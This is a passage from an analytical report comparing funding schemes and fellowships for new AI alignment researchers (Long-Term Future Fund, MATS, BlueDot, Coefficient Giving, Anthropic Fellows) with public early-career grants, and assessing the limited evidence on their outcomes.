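- $40,680 for nine months of tuition on a master's course in computer science
- $1,500 to rent computer chips for the applicant's first technical safety project.

Oliver Habryka, one of the fund's managers, usually set stipends at 30% below what the person could earn in industry. Much lower stipends would have driven talented people into ordinary technology jobs, and much higher ones might have attracted people who wanted an income without much supervision. He also thought self-employed people needed 20–40% more than employees, because they pay for their own health insurance, payroll taxes and administration. A university normally handles these costs for the winner of a public grant.

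### How the fund chose

The median applicant waited 29 days for an answer, whereas the New Innovator Award takes most of a year. The fund rejected about a quarter of applications at first sight and accepted 37% of the total, or 50% of those it fully assessed. These rates are hard to compare with the ERC's 8.8% in 2026, because the fund's applicants were different people asking for far less money.

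The managers mostly worked on AI safety and spent less than half their time on grants. One manager investigated each application, and the others could comment or vote. When one manager was very excited and the rest were neutral, the fund leaned towards making the grant. Zhang and colleagues defend this by arguing that grants one person is enthusiastic about are more likely to become rare big successes than grants everyone mildly approves of. In one case, the investigator strongly supported a $99,330 grant for AI safety websites. Two other managers who had studied it doubted that it was good enough, but it still passed the vote.

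This is close to the "golden ticket" that some researchers want public panels to adopt. But in Wang's 2026 study of rejected conference papers, relying on one enthusiastic reviewer worked no better than choosing by lottery.

Habryka's decision to back Alexander Turner shows how much the fund relied on its view of the person. Turner had worked on a mathematical account of when AI systems would seek power, and then on a theory of how they acquire values. Habryka disagreed strongly with both directions, and a review panel that scores the approach would have marked the application down. Habryka still recommended $220,000 for a year because Turner's work kept producing more insight than he had expected from an approach that looked fruitless. He also thought it especially important to reward work that proved a funder at least partly wrong.

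The same trust in people can leave a funder unable to judge the research. Habryka recommended $100,000 to cover half of Vanessa Kosoy's stipend for two years, based mainly on references and Kosoy's contributions to online discussions. The mathematics was dense, and Habryka hadn't found anyone who could explain it simply.

### Why the fund closed, and what replaced it

Caleb Parikh, who led the fund, gave several reasons for closing it. Other funders had set up large programmes of similar grants, and the fund's managers thought their other work would do more good. Parikh also found that some of the most exciting grants, including those to individuals, created legal risk for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that houses EA Funds. These grants took up a disproportionate amount of time, and Parikh began to limit the fund to considering grants the charity could easily handle. Some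 individuals avoid some of this difficulty by using a fiscal sponsor, an organisation that receives and administers a grant on their behalf.

EA Funds split the remaining money. About $2.8 million was for existing applicants and similar projects, mainly through a new platform called Lightcone Commons, where evaluators rank projects and each funder decides whose rankings to follow. About $0.9 million went to start the Transformative AI Fund, which has a full-time team. The old fund was spending roughly that much each month in spring 2023, so the new one will have to raise much more to match it.

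The new fund accepts applications at any time, including from individuals. Grants usually range from $10,000 to $150,000 and rarely exceed $300,000, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*. At its launch, the fund promised quick decisions but set no target time. Its emphasis is also different, because EA Funds argues that the field has plenty of ways to train people but lacks organisations to employ them. A researcher who wants to pursue an idea alone therefore now competes with people starting organisations.

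### Grants for changing career

Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, pays for graduate degrees, unpaid internships, independent study and periods of career exploration. Applicants submit a proposal and a personal statement of no more than 250 words each, a short budget and a CV, according to Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding*. The funder aims to decide within six weeks. It doesn't fix the number of grants and intends to support every application that meets its standard.

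The programme covers work on catastrophic biological risks as well as AI and is open to people at any career stage. Its examples of suitable applicants include a final-year undergraduate, a recent physics PhD who wants six months to learn machine learning, and a professor who wants a year's sabbatical to explore alignment.

BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, offers something similar with closer supervision. Its Career Transition Grants pay $20,000 to $200,000 to people who will work full-time on moving into AI safety or biosecurity. According to *Career Transition Grants*, decisions usually take about two weeks, and BlueDot has so far awarded $5.3 million over 84 grants, or about $63,000 each. Recipients send weekly updates and meet a BlueDot adviser to decide whether to continue, change or narrow the plan. If they find a full-time job, they return any unspent money.

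BlueDot also offers Rapid Grants of up to $20,000, and applying takes about 15 minutes. BlueDot Impact's *Grants* reports 1,359 of them, averaging about $3,200. The first 77 were much smaller, totaling just over $50,000, or about $650 each, and most paid for computing, according to BlueDot Impact's *We've given out $50,000 in rapid grants*.

Neither funder requires results for the proposed work, but BlueDot wants evidence that applicants are "already moving", such as recent research, writing or technical projects. This creates a milder version of NIH's problem with preliminary data, because someone with savings or a flexible job can produce a work sample more easily than someone with neither. BlueDot reduces the problem by accepting comparable work from other fields, and a Rapid Grant could pay for a first sample.

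### Fellowships with a mentor

MATS, a non-profit based mainly in Berkeley and London, pairs fellows with experienced researchers for about three months. Its next round runs for 12 weeks from January 2027. MATS will pay a stipend of $6,400 a month, provide up to $16,000 a month for computing in technical subjects, and cover housing, meals and travel. Applicants need no experience in AI safety. They first apply to a broad track, such as theory or policy. Those who advance then apply to particular mentors, who may require interviews, coding tests or writing samples.

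Fellows' freedom to choose a topic depends on the mentor. The projects in MATS's *Autumn 2026* range from one on cybersecurity benchmarks, where the mentors assign the direction, to one on biological threats, where fellows have "wide latitude" if the mentor agrees the plan is useful and feasible. Fellows meet their mentors for at least an hour a week.

After the main MATS programme, fellows can apply for another 6 to 12 months of funding and mentoring, and roughly 80% of those who apply get it. An extended fellowship lasts about 9 to 15 months in all, which is longer than many career grants.

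Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs a four-month fellowship. It began as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people, and Anthropic has since supported more than 200 fellows. The company's researchers pitch projects that match its priorities, and each fellow chooses one and helps shape it. Fellows must program well, but they don't need a doctorate, published papers or experience in machine learning. For the cohorts starting in May and July 2026, Anthropic offered $3,850 a week, or about $67,000 over four months, and roughly $15,000 a month for computing. Applicants needed the right to work in the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada.

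OpenAI (2026) is running a similar five-month pilot from September 2026 to February 2027. Fellows receive a stipend, computing resources and mentoring, and OpenAI expects them to produce a substantial output, such as a paper or dataset.

A mentor can steer a newcomer away from ideas that others have already tried. But because fellows need a mentor, these programmes are a poor way to fund an idea that no established researcher believes in. A fellow who hopes to finish a paper in three or four months also has good reason to choose a project that will probably work. Short projects can still produce surprising results. For example, Anthropic fellows found that a model trained on number sequences from another model that "loves" owls can pick up the same preference, although the numbers have nothing to do with owls.

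### A fellowship for risky research by young academics

The AI2050 Early Career Fellowship, run by Eric and Wendy Schmidt's philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, is the closest of these schemes to the New Innovator Award. It supports postdocs and researchers who don't yet have tenure, according to Schmidt Futures, the funder's sister organisation. When Schmidt Sciences (2024) announced its second cohort, it offered up to $300,000 over two years for bold work, which it said is often "risky, and hard to fund through traditional means".

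Of the 19 fellows in that cohort, 17 held or were about to take up university faculty posts. Like the New Innovator Award, the fellowship therefore mostly reaches people a university has already chosen to hire. It may be harder to enter than that award. Granted AI, a site that lists funding opportunities, describes selection as by closed nomination, so an unknown researcher couldn't simply apply. The fellowship also covers much more than alignment, and the cohort's projects included economics and energy storage.

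### Schemes that have paused or closed

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, is not taking applications for its fellowships in autumn 2026 and has not said when they will return. Its doctoral fellowship, one of the few long awards in the field, paid tuition for five years, a stipend of $40,000 a year and $10,000 for research expenses (Future of Life Institute, *Technical PhD Fellowships*). The postdoctoral fellowship paid $80,000 a year, and applicants needed a written promise of support from a mentor at a host institution (Future of Life Institute, *Technical Postdoctoral Fellowships*).

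Unusually, both fellowships required fellows to agree to give half their pay to charity if, within two years of finishing, they joined a company that was racing to build human-level AI without pushing for strong regulation. The institute listed Anthropic and OpenAI among those companies. Funders in this field thus disagree about whether a job at such a company is a good or harmful result of a fellowship.

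The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project has also closed to applications. Its first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. The institute had planned another round for summer 2026, but its *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme that year as unlikely. The scheme was never reserved for early careers. It welcomed people new to alignment, but applicants had to belong to a university, non-profit or company. Few people working alone could have managed on its payment terms either. The institute normally paid monthly in arrears, once researchers had reported on their milestones, according to its *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*.

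### The schemes side by side

The table omits the paused and closed schemes. It also omits OpenAI's fellowship because that is so far a single pilot. The AI2050 terms are from 2024, and Anthropic's stipend and work requirements are from its mid-2026 cohorts.

| Scheme | Career stage | Host institution | Sum and length | Mentoring | Choice of topic | Selection | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
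| Transformative AI Fund | Any | Not needed | Usually $10,000–150,000, no set length | No formal mentor | Applicant's own | Full-time staff, all year round | No set next step |
| Coefficient Giving career funding | Any | Not needed | No set sum, a few months to a full degree | No formal mentor | Applicant's own plan | Staff and sometimes outside advisers, about 6 weeks | Recipient looks for a job or more funding |
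| BlueDot Career Transition Grant | Any | Not needed | $20,000–200,000, agreed length | Regular check-ins | Applicant's own, and BlueDot expects changes | Staff, some interviews, about 2 weeks | Recipient looks for a job or more funding |
| MATS | Any, from age 18 | MATS provides a workspace | $6,400 a month plus computing and housing, 12 weeks | At least an hour a week | Within a mentor's agenda | Two stages, often with tests or interviews | Often 6–12 more months |
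| Anthropic Fellows | Any | Anthropic provides a workspace | About $67,000 plus computing, 4 months | Close | Fellow picks from mentors' ideas | References, technical tests, interviews | Possible extension or job |
| AI2050 Early Career | Postdoc or pre-tenure | Usually a university | Up to $300,000, 2 years | Access to experts | Within AI2050's list of hard problems | Reportedly by nomination | No set next step |
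| New Innovator Award | Within 10 years of training, no major NIH grant | US institution and independent post | Up to $2.375 million in direct costs, 5 years | None | Applicant's own, and can change | Two groups of reviewers, most of a year | Ordinary NIH competition |
| ERC Starting Grant | Within 10 years of the doctorate, from 2027 | European host | Up to €1.5 million, 5 years | None | Applicant's own | Panels, outside specialists, interview | Competition for later-career ERC grants |

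A New Innovator Award pays for staff and equipment, while most career grants support one person and sometimes computing. The Long-Term Future Fund approved $220,000 for Turner's year, a large grant by its standards, but NIH pays more than twice that per year, on average, for a New Innovator Award.

Alignment funders don't require newcomers to win a faculty job first, which is the biggest barrier to the public schemes. But they offer less protection if a project fails. A New Innovator awardee may still have a university post, at least until the tenure review, while a career-grant recipient may have no job at all.

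### Training, field change and speculative research

Alignment funders often use similar grants for three different purposes:

| Purpose | Example | What failure would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Tuition for a master's degree | The person doesn't gain useful skills |
| Field change | Six months for an engineer to study AI safety and look for work in it | The person finds no way to contribute |
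| Speculative research | A year's stipend to pursue an unproven theory | The theory leads nowhere |

Only speculative research is what NIH means by a high-risk project. The other two carry a risk about the person, even if that person spends the whole grant on conventional work.

Grants meant to build skills also call for a different kind of selection than grants for speculative research. When the Long-Term Future Fund paid for Gabriel Mukobi's master's degree, some managers doubted the research Mukobi had proposed, but they didn't think this mattered much for a grant meant to build skills. They compared Mukobi with typical MATS graduates instead. If they had been funding the same proposal as speculative research, those doubts might have been decisive.

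Whether a grant succeeded also depends on what the funder wanted from it. An engineer might spend six months testing a theory, find that it is wrong, and then be hired by a safety team impressed by the tests. A funder that wanted more alignment researchers would count this as a success, while one that wanted the theory to work would count it as a failure, though a useful one if the engineer published the result. A funder that doesn't state its goal in advance can nearly always find some measure by which the grant succeeded.

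Coefficient Giving's programme mainly supports training and changing fields, while BlueDot's mainly supports changing fields. Coefficient Giving accepts career plans that are "uncertain or even unlikely to work out". One recipient, Bryce Cai, planned to work through introductory AI safety projects, but was offered a biosecurity internship and took it with the funder's support. This flexibility is welcome, but it has little to do with whether the funder would back an improbable theory.

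MATS and Anthropic combine training with research. The Long-Term Future Fund paid for all three purposes. Its successor can too, but puts more weight on founding organisations.

### Which schemes reserve money for risky work

AI2050 is the only alignment-related scheme in the table that both limits applicants by career stage and asks for risky research, and alignment is just one of its subjects. The rest are open to people at any stage. MATS and Anthropic attract many newcomers because they require little experience, but neither reserves places for projects that will probably fail.

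The Transformative AI Fund is the most explicit about failure. EA Funds expects that "most of these grants will yield no or modest returns" and that a few great successes will justify the whole portfolio. The same argument supports funding 30 projects that each have a 5% chance of success. But the fund doesn't reserve a share of its budget for unlikely research, and many of its failures may have ordinary causes, such as a new organisation being unable to recruit.

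A funder can also abandon a general tolerance of failure more easily than a fixed budget for high-risk grants. The Long-Term Future Fund raised its bar when money ran short in late 2022, and Bergal and colleagues estimate that the new bar would have ruled out 28% of the grants the fund had made earlier that year. They don't report whether speculative grants would have been hit hardest. In an experiment by Carson and colleagues, divisive proposals were hit hardest when scientists had to make cuts.

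### Why alignment grants are short and small

EA Funds makes small grants for several reasons. Many large funders don't handle them, and a pilot project may depend on a first $25,000. A small fund can also act quickly, which matters because applicants who wait too long may settle for a PhD or a secure job. Open applications also help it find projects that nobody would have thought to request.

BlueDot treats its grants more like experiments. It expects plans to change and wants recipients to have learned something and produced something useful even if the original path fails. A short grant limits how much is spent to find out whether that path works.

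Small grants also let a funder commit in stages. The Long-Term Future Fund gave Turner $30,000 in 2020, $30,000 in 2021 and $31,500 in 2022 before it approved the much larger sum. Suppose a funder has $1 million and each researcher costs $100,000 a year. It could support five people for two years, or it could support 12 people for six months ($600,000) and then the best four for another year ($400,000). The staged plan gives more than twice as many people a chance, and the funder knows more when it makes its largest commitments.

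This works only if six months is long enough to tell who is doing well. If a theory needs two years to produce anything, its author will look much the same at six months as someone with no good ideas, and the second round of money will go to people whose projects produced early results. Researchers will expect this and choose projects that can show results within six months.

### The case for longer grants

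If a funder takes six weeks to decide, someone on a six-month grant must reapply after about four and a half months to avoid a gap in funding, and can show only the work done by then. On such grants, James Rothman's five years without a sign of success would have required about ten applications.

People who depend on renewals also bear the risk that the funder runs out of money. In July 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund had $992,870 in reserve, about one month's spending, and had put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that met its standard. A researcher nearing the end of a six-month grant might have had to leave the field, however well the work was going, while one with a two-year grant already paid out would have had time to wait for the fund to recover.

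Working alone has other drawbacks. The managers who assessed Mukobi's application thought master's students had more social support and better safeguards for their mental health than independent researchers. The Future of Life Institute's five-year fellowship, now suspended, offered some of that stability and time to pursue a hard problem. A series of short grants doesn't provide the same stability or time.

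A long grant doesn't have to tie a researcher to one topic, so it can still work in AI, which is changing so fast that a five-year plan may be out of date within a year or two. New Innovators keep their money when they change direction, and an alignment funder could offer an individual the same terms for two or three years at far lower cost.

MATS compromises by following a 12-week fellowship with an extension that most applicants get. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute also renewed most of its investigators, but gave them five years to prove themselves first.

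## What is known about the outcomes of alignment grants

A funder that backs newcomers in small stages learns from doing so only if it finds out what happened to the earlier grants. Coefficient Giving probably knows more than anyone else about the outcomes of alignment grants. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, its staff write that they have made hundreds of AI grants since 2015 and have learned from private information about the results. Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, says that Coefficient Giving has also investigated MATS's impact in detail several times but never published the results.

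Public evidence on the outcomes of alignment grants is much more limited. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, Laura Thomas-Walters audited 17 programmes that train or place people in AI safety, including MATS, BlueDot and Anthropic's fellowship. None had published a comparison of its participants with rejected applicants or any other group. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims.

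### An outside review of early grants

In 2021, Nuño Sempere reviewed two early rounds of the fund's grants in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*. He assessed 23 grants worth $803,650 and left out five more, worth $195,000, because of conflicts of interest. He worked mostly alone and briefly searched Google and two online forums, LessWrong and the EA Forum, for signs of what each grantee had done. The grantees had at least two years to produce something before his review.

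| Sempere's verdict | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Eleven grants met or beat expectations, but the success rate depends on which grants one counts:

| Grants counted | Share of grants that succeeded | Share of money |
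|---|---|---|
| The 17 with enough information | 65% | 63% |
| All 23 that Sempere assessed | 48% | 41% |
| All 28, including the five he left out | 39% | 33% |

Sempere mentions a success rate of 30 to 40% but doesn't show how he calculated it. The last row comes closest to that range, but it counts the five omitted grants as failures, and there is no reason to think they all failed.

The six grants with very little information affect the success rate most. They averaged about $48,000, compared with $30,000 for the rest, which is why the success rate for all 23 is lower when measured by dollars than by number of grants. Sempere at first took a grantee's silence as a bad sign, but when he followed up on some grants, he found work that was unpublished or hard to find. If all six had succeeded, the success rate by number of grants would be 74% (17 of 23).

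These success rates also cover a very mixed set of projects. The April 2019 round included several grants for independent alignment research, but also $39,000 for Robert Miles's videos about alignment, $26,250 for a one-day biosecurity summit, and $50,000 for a community centre in Moscow (Long-Term Future Fund, 2019). Sempere kept his verdicts on individual grants private, apart from two examples, because he feared that a mistaken verdict could hurt someone. His review therefore gives no separate success rate for research.

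The two public examples show how rough the verdicts were. Miles's videos did better than expected. The nine he made after the grant averaged 107,000 views, up from about 20,000 before, but Sempere couldn't tell whether they had turned anyone into a researcher or donor. The Moscow centre did as well as expected, judging mainly by its organiser's own account.

The assessment of a grant can also change. Zhang and colleagues report that the fund later gave Miles another $121,575. They still thought highly of his videos, but noted that he had not released one for about a year.

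Sempere was disappointed by the success rate at first, but later thought it might be about right for a fund that backs long shots. If 48% of equally sized grants succeed and the rest are worthless, the fund breaks even when each success is worth about twice its cost. At a 5% success rate, each success would need to be worth 20 times its cost. Sempere did not measure how valuable the successes were, so his review can't show whether they made up for the failures.

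He also noticed that people with experience of the task they proposed did much better, though the evidence is tentative because there were only 23 grants, of many kinds. A funder could raise its success rate by selecting for such experience but, like BlueDot's preference for people who are "already moving", this would favour those who can afford to start unpaid.

In 2023, three years before the Long-Term Future Fund closed, a reader asked its managers how many people who had received grants to learn new skills were doing useful work several years later. The managers replied that they had nothing public yet, but that their own quick checks were encouraging. They expected to publish retrospective evaluations, preferably with help from outside groups.

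### Who has followed up fellows

Fellowships have better data on outcomes than career grants do, because their organisers can survey each year's alumni. MATS did so in 2024 and 2025. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay collected the LinkedIn profiles of people from nine fellowships in AI safety and governance.

Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* covers a programme in which small teams of newcomers work with a mentor on a project for a few weeks. The camp's organisers commissioned the assessment, and Arb's two directors are alumni of the camp, although the lead investigator worked independently of them. *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, by a member of Coefficient Giving's grant-making staff, describes the funder's own surveys.

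| Who ran it | People covered | Response rate | Main outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, 2024 | 72 alumni | 46% | Jobs, publications, what MATS contributed |
| MATS, 2025 | 123 alumni | Not stated | Jobs, publications, later funding |
| Clay | 647 current fellows and alumni | None, as he used public profiles | Still in the field, further fellowships |
| Arb, survey | 24 participants | About 10% | Whether the camp changed their career |
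| Arb, tracking | 101 participants | None, as it used public records | Publications, career changes |
| Coefficient Giving, 2023 | 329 people in or near the field | Not stated | What had shaped their careers |

None of them includes a comparison group.

### Getting a job in the field

In the 2024 survey, 78% of respondents were working on alignment, 49% in jobs or internships and 29% independently. If the 72 respondents were 46% of the alumni, there were about 157 alumni. The share of all alumni working on alignment could therefore range from 36%, if no nonrespondents worked on it, to 90%, if all of them did. It is probably below 78%, because people who have left a field have less reason to answer a survey about it.

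Clay also found that about 80% of alumni were still in AI safety. He produced the figure quickly, did not formally define working in the field, and missed anyone who didn't list the fellowship on LinkedIn. About 11% had gone on to another fellowship, which keeps them in the field but is not a lasting job. He estimated that another 4.5% worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams, which some funders would consider a harmful outcome.

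The employment figures from MATS's 2025 survey are inconsistent. Its table implies that 95% of respondents worked at AI safety organisations and 81% at leading AI companies, but the accompanying text gives 50% to over 80% for safety organisations. MATS (2026) also advises treating the survey as an upper bound, because successful alumni are more likely to reply.

A high employment rate doesn't show that a programme caused anyone to enter the field. In MATS's 2024 survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without any stipend. Thomas-Walters points out that people this motivated are also the most likely to have entered alignment research on their own.

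In 2023, Coefficient Giving asked people who were already working on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, what had influenced them. Sixty per cent of respondents included a programme or organisation that the funder's team was funding among their four most important influences. University groups came first, at 25%, while only 2% named MATS. Someone who completed a programme and then left for an ordinary job would not have been in the sample, so the survey doesn't measure how often the programmes work.

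Arb made the most careful attempt to count people who would not otherwise have joined the field. Of 101 participants in three online camps, 21 published on AI for the first time afterwards. Arb then excluded those with earlier research experience in AI or a related field, which left eight people (8%) whose careers the camp had plausibly changed. In its survey, four of the 24 respondents called the camp pivotal. If the camp changed no careers among those who didn't reply, these four would be 1.6% of the 249 participants.

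The difference greatly changes the estimated cost per new researcher. Arb assumed that 5–10% of participants became researchers because of the camp, and that the camp cost $60,000 to $300,000 per 100 participants. Its central estimates were $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher, less than the $53,000 that the Long-Term Future Fund paid on average for a year of learning new skills. At the 1.6% rate, the same budgets give about $38,000 to $188,000 per new researcher, so the camp may no longer be the cheaper option.

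A programme can change someone's career without adding a researcher to the field, because the alumnus may take a job that an equally good candidate would otherwise have filled. Thomas-Walters found no programme in the audit that had published anything on this. The gap is serious given the estimate she cites that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete AI safety research fellowships in 2026.

Kidd replied that MATS exists mainly to get talented people into the field faster, and that speed matters if powerful AI is only a few years away. Other commenters on the audit added that fellowships save employers work in finding and testing candidates. Both benefits could be real even if no extra people entered the field. But a programme that claims them should measure time to first job or employers' hiring costs, because an employment rate doesn't show either.

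### Producing research

In MATS's 2024 survey, 68% of respondents had published alignment research during or since the programme. The most common form was a LessWrong post, which 45% had written. These posts can contain good research, but they don't have to pass peer review.

The 2025 survey separates out papers at leading conferences. The table combines MATS's figures for 106 respondents:

| Respondents | Any publication | Paper at a leading conference |
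|---|---|---|
| Earlier rounds (73 people) | 77% | 40% |
| Two most recent rounds (33 people) | 36% | 18% |
| All (106 people) | 64% | 33% |

The recent fellows have had less time to publish, so their lower figures don't show that MATS was getting worse. Judging a short fellowship soon after it ends can be misleading.

In the 2024 survey, 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. The combined figure doesn't show how many answered "probably". Alumni also can't easily know what they would have done without the program, though they may be better at judging smaller effects. One in ten said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months.

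The Long-Term Future Fund's evidence on research consists of individual cases. Zhang and colleagues describe several grants that they found interesting. Gabriel Mukobi, whose master's degree the fund paid for, produced several publications, was accepted by four of the six PhD programmes he applied to, and finished early, leaving some of the money unspent. Joshua Clymer used a $1,500 computing grant to finish a paper and a benchmark. He and his co-authors found that models trained to follow instructions on easy tasks didn't naturally do so on hard ones, even when they probably knew the answers.

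Clymer's result is useful, although it counts against a hopeful idea about alignment. But managers who select interesting grants will include few that produced nothing, so these cases can't show how often such grants work.

### Producing research that others build on

A speculative grant is most valuable if it changes what other researchers do. Alignment funders have published very little evidence on whether their grants do this. Arb said it could not measure the quality of research by AI Safety Camp participants, and most surveys measure nothing beyond whether someone has published.

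The clearest case, though disputed, is the work on sparse autoencoders by several independent researchers whom the fund supported. Sparse autoencoders break down a language model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. Anthropic published similar work around the same time, and Zhang believes it later hired some of these researchers. Zhang, who is not a specialist, ranked both groups' research on the method among the most meaningful advances of 2023 in AI safety and in understanding how models work.

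A senior safety researcher who read a draft strongly disagreed. The researcher thought that Anthropic's work, unlike the independent work, gave others enough evidence to justify extending it. If so, the field might have taken up the method just as quickly without the grants. Zhang found this plausible but not overwhelmingly convincing. Zhang and the reviewer agreed that the independent researchers had produced something but disagreed about whether it mattered, which counting papers or jobs could not have settled.

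New organisations can also have a lasting influence, but credit for them is difficult to divide. Marius Hobbhahn began alignment research on the side with a Long-Term Future Fund grant in 2022. He then attended MATS and founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. He has said that Apollo would not exist without MATS. AI Safety Camp also lists two Apollo founders among its alumni. If the fund, MATS and the camp each claimed Apollo as a success, a donor who added up their results would count it three times.

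Jesse Hoogland gave a more modest account of MATS's influence on his organisation, Timaeus, which studies how a model's abilities develop during training. He thought similar research would probably have appeared anyway, but that MATS had brought it forward by more than a year.

Citations would be an easy first measure of influence. According to MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, the programme already records paper and citation counts in a tracker with 584 entries for its alumni. Citations miss much of the value of research that companies use privately, and they undervalue slow-moving theory. Kidd has suggested asking a panel of experts to assess what fellows produce. NIH's evaluators did something similar when they asked senior scientists to rate papers without telling them which grant had funded each one. An alignment funder could do the same and include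 rejected applicants' papers, although many reviewers in such a small field would recognise the work.

### Working alone

The main criticism of career grants is that they leave people without the mentoring, feedback and security that a good job provides. Some of the evidence comes from researchers themselves. One MATS alumnus described independent research as "incredibly grueling and lonesome" and said contacts from the programme made a great difference. Another had spent years applying for jobs in AI safety and found living on short grants too stressful.

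When the Long-Term Future Fund ran short of money in 2023, one person who had applied in April emailed twice over the next four months and received no reply. A manager apologised. A salaried researcher would have heard if their employer had money problems.

In the 2024 survey of MATS alumni, 82% called their peers the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value, and 72% said the same of mentorship. Respondents had chosen a mentored programme, so they may value company and guidance more than researchers who prefer to work alone.

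The best defence of career grants is that many newcomers can't get a mentor. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that AI safety organisations lack senior researchers who can supervise junior ones. Someone rejected by every fellowship may have to choose between working alone and leaving the field. A career grant should be compared with that person's alternatives, which may not include a supervised job.

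Independent work can also follow mentored work. Nearly three in ten respondents to MATS's 2024 survey were working independently after the programme. One person who commented on Arb's assessment had left a job, joined AI Safety Camp, attended MATS twice and then spent about a year on independent research, with more than eight months of funding left. A grant at that stage goes to someone who already has contacts they can ask for advice.

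A funder can pay for some of the missing support. The Long-Term Future Fund gave Lisa Thiergart and Monte MacDiarmid $40,000 to work with outside writers on turning research they had posted online into an academic paper, partly so that academics would criticise it. In 2019, the fund gave $30,000 each to three independent researchers with unusual theories, and said that staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an alignment research group, would assess their work. Those assessments would help the fund judge the results, but they aren't the same as regular advice during the work.

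Higher pay can compensate for some of the insecurity. One reader asked why the fund based its stipends on industry salaries instead of academic ones. Another replied that much of a professor's reward is prestige and tenure, which the fund couldn't offer.

Working outside an institution has advantages for some projects. Zhang recommended $17,000 for an anonymous researcher to study the security risks of new biotechnology, partly because academics are under pressure to publish and this work required discretion. Independent alignment researchers can also pursue ideas that no employer believes in.

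These accounts make a good case against leaving beginners to work alone on six-month grants. They make a weaker case against funding people who already have research experience and contacts, and Sempere's observation about experienced grantees supports this distinction. But nobody has published a comparison between people who worked alone and similar people who had a mentor, so the size of the disadvantage is unknown.

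### What rejected applicants could show

Thomas-Walters proposes comparing people who narrowly won a place on a programme with those who narrowly missed one, as other researchers have done for Veni and ERC grants. An evaluator could check from public profiles whether each person was working full-time on AI safety 18 months after the decision, and whether they had published. This wouldn't require a survey or any change to how programmes choose people.

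Such a comparison works best when the ranking near the cut-off is partly a matter of luck, and the evidence suggests that it is. *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* argues that people often misjudge who will do well. Thomas-Walters cites its example of a senior researcher who rated 60 junior researchers and later rated them again. The two who eventually did best were first rated "somewhat above average" and "below average". At MATS, information from applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows, depending on the round. Those figures cover only people who were admitted, so applications may separate strong candidates from weak ones better across the whole pool.

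About 2,200 people applied to MATS's summer 2026 round. On the main research track, roughly the top 600 by score went on to the final stage, where mentors ranked those who had applied to them. MATS then made about 120 offers and put another 63 people on a waiting list.

The sharp cut-off at 600 is of little use for a study. Mentors almost never ranked the lowest-scoring people in the final stage, so barely clearing the cut-off hardly changed anyone's chance of a fellowship. The waiting list is more promising, because an evaluator could compare the people on it who never got a place with the lowest-ranked fellows of the same mentors.

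One round would be too small to detect a modest effect. If half of the waiting-list group were working in the field after 18 months, a simple comparison with 63 people in each group could reliably detect an effect only if the fellowship raised this share to about 75%. Detecting a rise to 60% would take nearly 400 people in each group, or six rounds of this size. Thomas-Walters therefore suggests pooling data from several programmes.

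The Long-Term Future Fund's records could be just as useful for career grants. Its managers gave applications numerical ratings, and in 2023 the fund put its lowest-rated acceptable grants on hold. An evaluator could compare the people just above and below that cutoff. This would show what happened to similar applicants when the money stopped, and could show whether those who missed out dropped their speculative ideas, moved to safer ones or carried on unpaid. The fund has since closed, so the comparison depends on EA Funds keeping the ratings.

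Studies like these raise concerns about privacy and selective publication. Applicants submitted their details to get a grant or a place, so using them for research would require fresh consent or a proper legal basis, and no report should identify individuals. Many applicants value their privacy. Between January 2022 and April 2023, 52 of the fund's grantees asked it not to publish reports on their grants. A programme might also publish its analysis only if the results were flattering. Announcing the method and the outcomes to be measured in advance would make this harder, as would having someone judge the outcomes without knowing which applicants were accepted.

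Another objection is that a few exceptional people, who are never near the cut-off, may account for most of a programme's value. Someone who has helped select participants for ML4Good, which runs AI safety training camps, expects the best three in a group of 15 to achieve more than the other 12 combined. Thomas-Walters answers that the most impressive applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, and both claims could be true.

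Choosing at random among the strongest applicants would answer more of these questions. Kidd rejects this for MATS because its mentors are volunteers who insist on picking their own fellows, and because the most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear. Both objections to a lottery are reasonable, but neither applies to studying applicants MATS has already turned down.

The audit prompted ML4Good to publish an impact assessment with a response rate and the full cost per outcome. ML4Good also said it would aim to include a comparison group for its next intake.
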